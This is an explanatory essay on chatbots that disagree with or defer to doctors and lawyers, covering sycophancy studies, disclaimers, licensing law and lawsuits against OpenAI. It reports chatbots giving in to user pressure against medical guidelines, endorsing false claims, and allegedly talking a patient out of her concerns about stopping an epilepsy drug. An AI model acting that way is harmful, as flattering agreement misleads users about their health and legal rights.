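Chatbots' accuracy also depends on when the user makes a false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The models endorsed a false medical claim 2.53 percent of the time when it was in the user's first message, and 6.99 percent of the time when the user made it after the model had answered correctly. After a correct first answer, the odds that a model would endorse the claim were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user claimed no medical training.

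Deferring to physicians is often sensible, but it could lead a chatbot to accept a doctor's mistake. A chatbot may agree with a patient who writes "my doctor says this is normal" just because the patient cites a doctor, although Ping and colleagues tested only users who claimed to be physicians themselves.

Newer models aren't always more resistant to pressure from patients. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for treatment that went against medical guidelines. GPT-5-mini gave in 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for the older GPT-4.1-nano. Rates across all the models ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100 percent for Mistral-medium-3.1.

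The tendency can be at least partly corrected. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models from the GPT-4 generation to write that one drug was safer than another, although both names referred to the same drug. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. After the researchers told them that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, each model rejected 94 percent of the requests and gave the right reason.

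### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

As chatbots got better at answering medical questions, they gave fewer explicit warnings about their limits. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for those from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included such a statement, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash included one in about 2 percent of answers.

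The starting point of 26.3 percent comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may not represent 2022 well. The count also left out advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician", so chatbots may still send patients to a doctor, as they usually did in *Curbside Chatbots*, without describing their own limits. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested single questions through the programmers' interface, so they may have missed warnings that services such as ChatGPT display around the answer.

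Questions about drug safety and interactions were among the least likely to get a disclaimer, at 2.5 percent across all years, although stopping or changing a drug is a common way to disobey a doctor. For medical images, models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers, but a patient can't tell from a missing disclaimer whether the model is accurate enough to justify leaving it out. Restoring the old disclaimers might not help much, since *But it sounded confident* found that disclaimers made little difference to whether people wanted a second opinion.

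### Which of two disagreeing advisers is right

Even a weaker adviser is sometimes right when a stronger one is wrong. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with the older GPT-4 on 70 published cases. The two scored differently on 22, and GPT-4 did better on five of those. Comparing a professional with a chatbot also requires counting how often each does better when they differ. The simple calculation below illustrates this with invented probabilities.

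Suppose a yes-or-no question has one correct answer, such as whether a signed release bars a second lawsuit. A professional is right with probability *p* and a chatbot with probability *q*, and neither one's mistakes depend on the other's. When they disagree, exactly one of them must be right. The professional alone is right with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the chatbot alone with probability *q*(1 − *p*). After a disagreement, therefore:

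chance that the professional is right = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to 1,000 questions and a professional who is right 90 percent of the time.

| How often the chatbot is right | Disagreements | Professional right | Chance that the professional is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 420 | 360 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 0.32 |

When the weakest chatbot disagrees with her lawyer, the client can still be fairly confident in him. When a chatbot as accurate as the lawyer disagrees with him, the two are equally likely to be right, even though each is right nine times out of ten overall. When the best chatbot disagrees with him, the lawyer is probably wrong, but he is still right in about a third of these cases. Firing him over a single disagreement would therefore be rash, and the client would do better to ask him about it.

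The result depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the chatbot answers this user's question correctly given what this user has told it, not its score on a medical or legal exam. A chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time with the full file might be right only 60 percent of the time with a one-sided account. The chance that the professional is right when the two disagree would then rise from 0.32 to 0.86, with no change in the chatbot.

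The experiments suggest that missing information can matter this much. Adding test results, vital signs and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy in judging urgency from 54.6 to 77.9 percent, though it did not improve accuracy in emergencies. Bean and colleagues found an even larger gap for naming conditions. The professional can also lack information, as when a patient tells a chatbot about skipped doses but hides them from the doctor.

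The 90 percent accuracy assumed for the professional is also uncertain. People are more likely to consult a chatbot about advice that seems odd or comes from someone who has neglected them, and such advice may be wrong more often than usual. If the lawyer is right only 70 percent of the time in such cases, and the chatbot 60 percent, the chance that the lawyer is right when the two disagree falls from 86 percent to 61 percent.

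### Errors that both advisers share

A professional's mistakes and a chatbot's are rarely independent. A doctor and a chatbot may both miss an unusual disease because the textbooks hardly mention it, or because the patient never described the crucial symptom. If the professional is right 90 percent of the time and the chatbot 60 percent, independent errors would make both wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions. If both were wrong on 80 instead, they would disagree on 340 questions, and the professional would be right on 320 of those, or 94 percent.

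Shared errors therefore make the more accurate adviser, whether professional or chatbot, even more likely to be right when the two disagree. They also make agreement less reassuring. When a professional who is right 90 percent of the time agrees with a chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time, their shared answer is right 93 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 88 percent of the time if both are wrong on 80 of every 1,000 questions.

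A chatbot is less independent once it has read the professional's opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5 was right about 75 percent of the time on its own and about 96 percent after it received expert input. As the title indicates, clinicians' input could also steer models toward harmful recommendations. A patient who pastes in a doctor's letter gives the chatbot useful facts, but possibly also the doctor's mistake. If the chatbot then agrees with the doctor, that is weak evidence that the doctor is right.

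Many real questions also have more than two possible answers. If a doctor diagnoses a virus and a chatbot suggests an allergy, the patient may have neither.

### When a chatbot endorses most suspicions

Sycophancy changes the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 clients suspect their lawyers of misleading them, and ten are right. The chatbot endorses 80 percent of the true suspicions and 60 percent of the false ones.

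Suppose 100 clients ask a chatbot about their suspicions, and ten of the suspicions are justified. If the chatbot endorses eight of those and 54 of the 90 mistaken ones, only eight of the 62 clients it supports, or about 13 percent, are right. A client who thought she had a 10 percent chance of being right should therefore raise that estimate only to about 13 percent, however convincing the answer sounds. If the chatbot endorsed only nine of the 90 mistaken suspicions, its support would justify raising her estimate to 47 percent.

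Asking again can make the evidence even weaker. Suppose a client asks in two separate chats, the answers are independent, and she remembers only whether at least one agreed with her. At least one answer would support 96 percent of true suspicions and 84 percent of false ones, so the chance that her lawyer misled her would rise only from 10 to about 11 percent. She would learn more by counting both answers, including any that didn't support her suspicion. If the sycophantic chatbot declines to endorse her suspicion the first time she asks, the chance that her lawyer misled her falls from 10 to about 5 percent.

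## Licensing law and whether a chatbot can practise a profession

Unauthorized practice means doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals without holding the licence. Someone unlicensed may break the law even by giving excellent advice, so it makes little difference to licensing law whether a chatbot's answer is better than the professional's. A licensed lawyer who gives terrible advice may be negligent but still has the right to practise. Nippon's suit against OpenAI is among the first to accuse a chatbot's maker of unauthorized practice.

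### Why law and medicine require a licence

Clients and patients can rarely judge professional advice for themselves. A licence shows them that the adviser has passed examinations and answers to a body that can end the adviser's career. Licensing also gives judges and opposing parties some protection from hopeless court filings. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes the ban on unlicensed lawyers as protecting both the public and the legal system.

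American states haven't always been strict about who may practise law. As Kalish recounts, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to do so in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851. But in 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, to protect litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

Restrictions on who may practise law can protect clients from bad advice, but lawyers also profit from keeping out cheaper competitors. In a letter opposing such restrictions, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, quote a law professor's remark that lawyers have historically used these statutes against estate agents, bankers and insurance adjusters.

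Anyone may publish general information about the law, such as "A release normally bars a second lawsuit over the same claim." Regulated advice is advice tailored to one person's case, which the law lets only licensed professionals give, such as "The release you signed bars your claim, so don't file." In medicine, a leaflet on the side effects of lamotrigine is information, while a schedule for taking a particular patient off it is regulated advice.

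Judges have struggled to define the practice of law. In *Paul Dressel v Ameribank* (2003), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected its own earlier view that a lasting definition was impossible because the work changes with business and society. It defined legal practice as help that requires legal discretion and profound legal knowledge, which did not include a bank's completion of standard mortgage documents.

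A chatbot conversation can cross this boundary within two messages, once the user pastes in her own letter. Pierga applies *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota decision under which a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone receives legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. Pierga argues that a human who had answered Dela Torre as ChatGPT allegedly did would probably have been practising law. The comparison is imperfect because the adviser in *Togstad* was a licensed lawyer. The court had to decide whether he owed a duty of care to the woman who consulted him, not whether he was allowed to practise.

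### Legal software before chatbots

In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare their own legal documents. The Texas committee that polices the unauthorized practice of law sued, and in January 1999 a federal judge ordered the company to stop selling the program in the state. Texas law reserved for lawyers any service that requires legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will. According to Past Paper Hero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, a study aid for law students, the judge held that a company could practise law without personal contact with the customer.

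The ban didn't last the year. While Parsons appealed, Texas legislators exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The federal appeals court then cancelled the ban without deciding whether the judge had been right (Fifth Circuit, *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, 1999). The Legislative Reference Library of Texas lists a Parsons representative among the witnesses who supported the exemption, and no witnesses against it. A prominent notice was enough to make Parsons's program legal, but it is less clear that the exemption, written with form-filling software in mind, also covers a program that tells a client whether her lawyer is wrong.

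A Missouri decision was less favourable to LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents. Customers sued over its online questionnaire, which selected later questions based on earlier answers and then assembled the document. A customer without children, for instance, received a will with no gifts to children. The judge's order, *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc* (Laughrey, 2011), notes that the customers did not object to LegalZoom's blank forms.

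*Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Judge Laughrey as seeing "little or no difference" between LegalZoom's questionnaire and a Missouri lawyer who asks a client questions and then prepares a document. In her view, using a computer program instead of pen and paper did not change "the essence of this transaction". She let most of the case go forward, and LegalZoom later settled.

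A chatbot tailors its answers far more than LegalZoom's software, which gave identical documents to customers who entered identical information. Under Laughrey's reasoning, this tailoring should bring a chatbot closer to practising law. But LegalZoom also had employees who checked customers' answers for inconsistencies, and its advertisements promised that after a few questions "LegalZoom takes over". A chatbot's maker could reply that its users, by contrast, stay in charge of the work.

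The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further than Laughrey. It ruled that a company had practised law in California through software that prepared bankruptcy papers, according to FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit*. The software also chose which property the debtor should try to keep from creditors, a decision lawyers normally advise on.

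The FTC (2025) accused DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", of deceptive advertising, and avoided the question of whether it was practising law. The agency alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

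DoNotPay could comply with the advertising rule by toning down its claims without improving its chatbot's answers. But the order gives companies a reason to test their chatbots before comparing them with lawyers.

### The Illinois argument against OpenAI

Nippon's claim that OpenAI practised law without a licence has four premises:

1. Nobody may practise law in Illinois without a licence from the state's Supreme Court.
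2. Practising law includes advising clients and drafting court papers, even for someone who never appears in court.
3. ChatGPT advised Dela Torre and drafted her motions.
4. OpenAI, which has no licence, did this work through ChatGPT.

The licence requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Attorney Act*, which also bars unlicensed people from charging for legal services or advertising them. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America relies on a 1933 Illinois Supreme Court decision that defines legal practice as covering "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. Taken literally, this definition might cover an accountant who explains a tax rule to a customer.

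Nippon's hardest step is showing that OpenAI itself practised law. Curtis-Ives (2026) points out in *ChatGPT on trial* that the Attorney Act applies to a "person", and that ChatGPT can't join a bar, face professional discipline or sign a motion. Nippon answers this by suing the company rather than the program, and Illinois's general rules for reading statutes allow "person" to include corporations. A judge would still have to accept that a company practises law when its software answers a customer whose case no employee has handled.

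Illinois has another statute that fits a company better. The Illinois General Assembly's *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (2005), which dates from 1917, makes it unlawful for a corporation "to render or furnish legal services or advice". Kalish calls it the obvious fit and notes that Nippon didn't plead it. Nippon may have left it out because the 1917 law sets a maximum fine of $500, while the Attorney Act allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 as well as actual damages. The 1917 law also exempts non-profit corporations, which might have protected the OpenAI Foundation, though not the for-profit company that runs ChatGPT.

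Under another exception, which dates from 1917, a corporation may supply information to a lawyer who takes full responsibility for it toward the client. OpenAI could therefore probably help Dela Torre's lawyer draft a motion, even if the statute barred it from drafting the same motion for Dela Torre herself.

OpenAI argues that Dela Torre did the legal work herself. In RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company says she was entitled to represent herself and "to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so". The Attorney Act lets people conduct their own cases without a licence, but that right doesn't extend to everyone who helps them. In *City of Chicago v. Witvoet*, an Illinois appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a husband act as his wife's attorney. Dela Torre's right to represent herself therefore protects OpenAI only if ChatGPT was a tool she used rather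 than something acting as her attorney.

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". Kalish accuses the company of trying to benefit from two incompatible positions, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a calculator can help with a tax return without any knowledge of tax law.

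Still, the argument is hard to accept for a program that, according to Nippon, passed the bar exam with a score of 297. If predicting words can never count as using legal knowledge, no language model could ever practise law, however good its advice or however many people relied on it. Laughrey also gave a good reason to look at the service a customer receives rather than at how it is produced.

According to Kalish, Nippon replies that product law makes OpenAI responsible for its tool. That may be true, but a drug company is responsible for its pills without practising medicine. Nippon's reply therefore supports a defective-product claim better than an unauthorized-practice claim. Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specializes in AI, reaches a similar view in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. He thinks the unauthorized-practice claim focuses on the wrong question, and he finds Nippon's other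 claims more interesting because they don't require a court to hold that an AI can practise law.

OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, according to Nippon. Kahana regards this as a disclaimer that shifts blame to users, since the system itself worked as before.

The case was still pending in October 2026. Nippon wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Such an order would affect people who have never had a lawyer as much as those who dismiss one, because the Attorney Act doesn't distinguish between them.

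### A book, a form-filler, a friend and a chatbot

Suppose Dela Torre had read a book on reopening federal cases. The author would have explained the rules to every reader and left her to apply them to her own settlement. Even if the book was wrong, few people would say the author had acted as her lawyer.

A form-filling program would have asked her questions and produced a motion. Texas would allow this if the program carried a clear notice, while Laughrey's decision suggests that a Missouri court might not. Someone who operates such a program for another person runs a greater legal risk. Techdirt's *Making A Will With Quicken WillMaker Is Unauthorized Practice Of Law?* reports that a court found that an insurance agent had practised law by filling in a will program for a client.

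Kalish thinks that if a friend had done what ChatGPT allegedly did, it would be an "open-and-shut case" of unauthorized practice. That is plausible for a friend who drafts dozens of motions, because Illinois is strict about representation in court. According to Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Court & Hearings*, even parents can't act as lawyers for their own children there. Kalish's claim is much less plausible for a friend who only reads the lawyer's letter and calls it gaslighting. That friend has no client and has commented on the letter's tone without giving an opinion on whether the case can be reopened.

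The remark about gaslighting is also the answer that allegedly led Dela Torre to fire her lawyers. A ban on unlicensed legal advice might therefore cover the motions she filed afterward but not that earlier conversation.

A chatbot's maker sells it to everyone, like a book, but the chatbot can also assemble documents, like a form-filler, and respond to one person's facts and worries, like a friend. If courts look at what the user receives, a chatbot that drafts a motion resembles a friend who drafts one, but if they look at what the company does, OpenAI resembles a publisher. The first approach makes more sense for protecting clients, since a bad motion does the same harm whoever wrote it. But it would also ban a correct warning that a client's lawyer is about to miss a deadline.

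### Medicine, therapy and investment advice

New York law defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease or other physical condition. A website that lists possible causes of dizziness does none of this for a particular patient. ChatGPT allegedly told Scott Winters that his dizziness came from dysautonomia, which sounds like a diagnosis, and Bowen Wan's schedule for stopping lamotrigine looks much like a prescription. An unlicensed human who did either as a business could face prosecution in most states. The difficulty with a chatbot, as with the unlicensed practice of law, is that a court would have to find that the company practised medicine through its software.

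Illinois has addressed this difficulty for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that discusses someone's troubles without claiming to provide therapy may fall outside it.

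Federal investment law also distinguishes general advice from personal advice. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires many people who give paid advice about securities to register, but exempts genuine publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters whose publisher had lost his registration as an adviser, because their advice was impersonal. A chatbot that explains index funds is like such a newsletter. One that reviews a user's savings and tells her to ignore her adviser's plan is harder to defend as a publication, although its maker could argue that users pay for general software, not investment advice.

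### Bans on claiming a licence and bans on giving advice

A legislature can ban chatbots from giving certain advice, or only from claiming to be licensed professionals when they give it. New York lawmakers have moved from the broader ban to the narrower one. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez compares a chatbot that falsely claims a medical licence with a human who impersonates a doctor. But her original bill also covered advice from chatbots that made no such claim. The Business Council of New York State opposed that bill in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) because it would make companies liable for any substantive response that would be unauthorized practice if a human gave it. The title of Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* indicates that users could have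 sued over such responses themselves.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) forbids companies only from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner. The attorney general, not the user, would sue and could seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. A company couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine, but it wouldn't be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

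LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the amended bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. On August 5, Gonzalez introduced a new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which keeps the ban on impersonation and adds teachers to the professions covered. These also include medicine, law, psychology and nursing, but not financial advice.

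California already has a narrower law of this kind. Since January 2026, AB 489 has barred companies from using terms or design features that suggest an AI system's health advice comes from a licensed professional. State licensing boards can enforce it.

A ban on impersonation prohibits a chatbot from calling itself a doctor, even if its medical advice is excellent, but does not stop one that calls itself an AI from telling a patient to stop her epilepsy drug. The published accounts of Dela Torre, Wan and Winters do not suggest that any of them mistook ChatGPT for a licensed human, so such a ban would probably have changed little for them. It would do more for someone who confides in a chatbot that presents itself as a therapist.

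In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorized people, including speaking for someone in court and conducting their litigation. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice, even for money, but it is an offence to pretend to be a solicitor. A chatbot that assessed a lawyer's letter would probably break no licensing rule. This long-standing approach shows that a legal system can function without reserving all legal advice for lawyers, though unlicensed human advisers have never served as many people as a chatbot can.

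### The free-speech objection

Lawyers and therapists do much of their work by talking, so licensing them restricts speech. In the United States, the First Amendment limits such restrictions. The law firm Haynes Boone describes the case of Serafine, a political candidate in Texas. The state's psychology board ordered her to stop calling herself a psychologist in her campaign. The Fifth Circuit largely sided with her. It also found that a provision reserving the "practice of psychology" for licensed psychologists restricted too much speech, and struck it down.

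*Upsolve v. James* is a closer parallel. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers without law licences to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits on a standard form. In 2022 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from prosecuting them. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2025, holding that the licensing rule restricts speech, but not based on its message. New York therefore has to show that the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, which is easier than meeting the strictest test. The court sent the case back for the judge to apply that standard.

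In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court sided with a licensed counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. As applied to her conversations with clients, the ban allowed her to express some views about sexuality and gender but not others. Licensing laws restrict who may give tailored advice rather than which opinions they may express, so *Chiles* doesn't make licences unconstitutional. But it makes it harder for states to treat everything a professional tells a client as conduct rather than speech.

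These cases suggest that the details of a chatbot law would matter greatly. A rule against disagreeing with a user's doctor would restrict only one opinion, and could block a correct warning about a dangerous drug. A ban on all tailored medical advice would at least treat agreement and disagreement alike. A ban on false claims to hold a licence would be easiest to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to deceptive advertising.

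Supporters of licensing can reply that states have always regulated advice to individual clients, and that Laughrey rejected LegalZoom's free-speech defence. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a language model's output. But even if OpenAI had no free-speech right in that output, users could argue for their own right to receive information.

### The access-to-justice objection

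A ban on tailored advice would do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask. Pierga notes that people representing themselves filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Some courts now offer such litigants chatbots. The federal court for northern New York has a virtual assistant that guides users through its procedures, and Alaska's courts have worked with LawDroid on another.

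People who could perhaps afford a lawyer also want online legal services. In a Harris Poll cited in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against* (2019), 76 percent of Americans aged 18 to 54 said they would use these services if doing so saved them money. Competition could lower prices for everyone, which is why the Justice Department and FTC have urged several states to reject rules that reserve too much work for lawyers.

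Cheap advice from a chatbot can still lead to large expenses for the person who follows it. Pierga mentions a Missouri appeals court that ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases. Bad filings also cost opponents money and take up judges' time, though neither chose to rely on the chatbot.

The access argument is weaker for people who already have a professional, as Dela Torre did. But a law that let chatbots advise only people without lawyers would be hard to enforce, because users could avoid mentioning their lawyer. It would also deny a second opinion to clients whose lawyers are neglecting them. The Texas exemption for software is a possible compromise, since it lets companies help users if they say openly what the product can't replace. That preserves access, but disclaimers have little effect on whether people seek another opinion,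 so legislators would need other safeguards against bad advice. Kahana, whom Pierga quotes, expects the Nippon case to push courts and regulators to define which legal uses of AI are safe from such claims.

### Confidentiality outside a licensed relationship

Attorney-client privilege, which usually keeps courts from making a lawyer reveal what a client said, may not protect a chat with an AI. *Posts by Bryan Hahm* tells litigators and clients to heed a federal judge's decision that a defendant in a securities case could not claim privilege for his conversations with Claude.

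That description fits *United States v. Heppner*, which Judge Jed Rakoff decided in New York in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare material about his possible defence. Rakoff held that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy. Heppner later shared the material with his lawyers, but that didn't make it privileged.

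Heppner also sought protection under the work-product rule, which covers material that a party or their lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Rakoff refused, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, since the chatbot might then have worked like an expert assisting them.

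A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a contrary result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare it, and the company she was suing demanded the records. The judge treated the records as protected work product, reasoning that ChatGPT was a tool rather than a person and that typing something into it was not like handing it to her opponent.

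The two decisions can be partly reconciled, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked him to do the work. A client who secretly checks her lawyer's advice with a chatbot may therefore be unable to protect those chats from disclosure, even though a self-represented litigant may be able to protect her preparations. If the client pastes in her lawyer's letter, she may also lose the letter's privilege, since Rakoff thought that sharing privileged information with Claude could waive it.

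The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not a company whose chatbot a patient consults directly. A patient who uploads a psychiatrist's notes to one has to rely on the company's privacy policy and consumer laws for protection.

The loss of confidentiality doesn't depend on how good the chatbot's answer is. Even a client who rightly suspects that her lawyer made a mistake could, by asking a chatbot about it, create a record that her opponent can use. She could reduce the risk by asking a second lawyer instead, whose advice would normally be privileged. She could also leave names and damaging facts out of her question, though the chatbot would then have even less information about her case.

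## Who is liable when a user follows the chatbot

Liability for advice normally requires harm, whereas a breach of licensing law does not. A patient who stops taking a dangerous drug after a chatbot's correct warning has no injury to sue over.

Users, their families and third parties have sued OpenAI after users followed ChatGPT's advice. Users and families, such as Scott Winters and Bowen Wan's parents, claim for their own injuries. Third parties, such as Nippon, never consulted the chatbot but bore the cost of what a user did. OpenAI can reply to users that they chose to follow the advice. A third party made no such choice, but it has to explain why OpenAI owed it a legal duty. State attorneys general have also sued on behalf of the public.

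The table gives the usual elements of each claim, which vary somewhat between states.

| Claim | Usual plaintiff | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | User or family | The company owed the user reasonable care, didn't take it, and so caused harm |
| Defective design | User or family | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused harm |
| Failure to warn | User or family | The company should have known of a risk, gave no adequate warning, and so caused harm |
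| Tortious interference | Third party | The company knew of a valid contract and intentionally, without justification, caused someone to break it, at a cost to the plaintiff |
| Aiding abuse of process | Third party | Someone misused a court's powers for an ulterior purpose, and the company knowingly helped |
| Consumer protection | State, sometimes users | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly |

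### Injured users and their families

To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonably careful company would have built, tested or monitored its chatbot differently. A wrong answer isn't enough by itself, just as a doctor who misses a rare disease isn't automatically at fault. In a malpractice case, another doctor can testify about what a competent doctor would have done, but there is no comparable settled standard for chatbot makers. Doctors have called ChatGPT's plan for Wan unsafe, so her parents may find it fairly easy to show that the advice was bad. It will be harder to show which precautions OpenAI should have taken.

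OpenAI probably can't avoid the question of liability by disowning ChatGPT's answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's negligent answer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That case was easier because the airline could have checked the answer against its own rules, whereas OpenAI doesn't have the user's medical file to check an answer against.

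Under product liability law, a maker can be responsible for harm from a defective product or a missing warning, sometimes without proof that it was careless. The parents of Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Tech Justice Law's announcement of the suit, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, calls ChatGPT "a defective AI product".

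In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A chatbot's correct disagreements with doctors would count as benefits. If ChatGPT caught more serious medical mistakes than it caused, OpenAI could defend letting it contradict doctors even though one patient came to harm. Winters would have a stronger case against something narrower, such as ChatGPT's alleged praise for staying away from the hospital, because OpenAI could remove that without losing many useful warnings.

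Liability alone gives companies little reason to preserve a chatbot's warnings that a professional may be wrong. If a chatbot agrees with a doctor's mistake, the patient will probably sue the doctor. A company that worries only about lawsuits may therefore prefer a chatbot that never contradicts a professional.

In a failure-to-warn claim, a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may not be enough for someone lowering her dose of an epilepsy drug. OpenAI could argue that Wan already knew of the danger because she kept raising concerns. Her parents could answer that ChatGPT kept talking her out of those concerns, which would be worse than giving no warning.

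These claims also depend on whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Futurism reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia pursue product claims against the company, its founders and Google.

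Conway's distinction could make patients' claims harder to win. Failing to check children's ages is a defect separate from any particular message, but Wan's parents object to a schedule for stopping a drug, which looks more like an idea. They could argue that the defect lies in how ChatGPT produced the schedule, for instance by agreeing with a user whatever the medical risk.

An older case shows why it may be hard to argue that a chatbot's advice is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be one. A chatbot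 that calculates a patient's next dose seems closer to a chart than to a mushroom book.

The parties in *Garcia* settled, so the ruling is one trial judge's view and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the Winters, Wan or Nelson suits.

### Nippon and the broken settlement

Tortious interference means wrongfully causing someone to break a contract with another person. Nippon should have little trouble showing that it had a valid contract, because a judge upheld the settlement and Dela Torre herself later called it "final and enforceable". Nippon puts its loss at about $300,000, mostly legal costs, and also wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal assistance.

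OpenAI could argue that she didn't break the settlement just by asking a judge to reopen the case, since court rules allow such requests. Her second lawsuit is a clearer breach because it allegedly repeated claims she had given up.

Nippon must also show that OpenAI had no justification. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a person may give truthful information or honest advice on request, even if someone then breaks a contract. A friend who sincerely told Dela Torre that her settlement was unfair would probably not be liable. Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer can be "honest". If they decided it couldn't, OpenAI might be liable for advice that a friend could lawfully give.

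Nippon cites *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) to show that software makers can be liable. The case concerned a program that played parts of the game World of Warcraft for its users, who had agreed not to use such programs. It supports Nippon's argument less than Nippon suggests, because the appeals court sent the interference claim back for trial without finding the maker liable. The program was also made for one game, whose rules its maker knew, while ChatGPT has many uses that don't break anyone's contract.

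Abuse of process means using a court's powers for a purpose they weren't designed for. Nippon argues that Dela Torre filed motions out of revenge and that ChatGPT helped her. But Illinois courts have generally read "process" narrowly, to mean orders issued in the court's name rather than papers the parties write. The subpoena Dela Torre issued in a closed case fits that definition, but most of her motions may not. Nippon cites no Illinois decision for extending liability to helpers, relying instead on decisions from South Carolina, New Mexico, North Carolina and a federal appeals court in New York.

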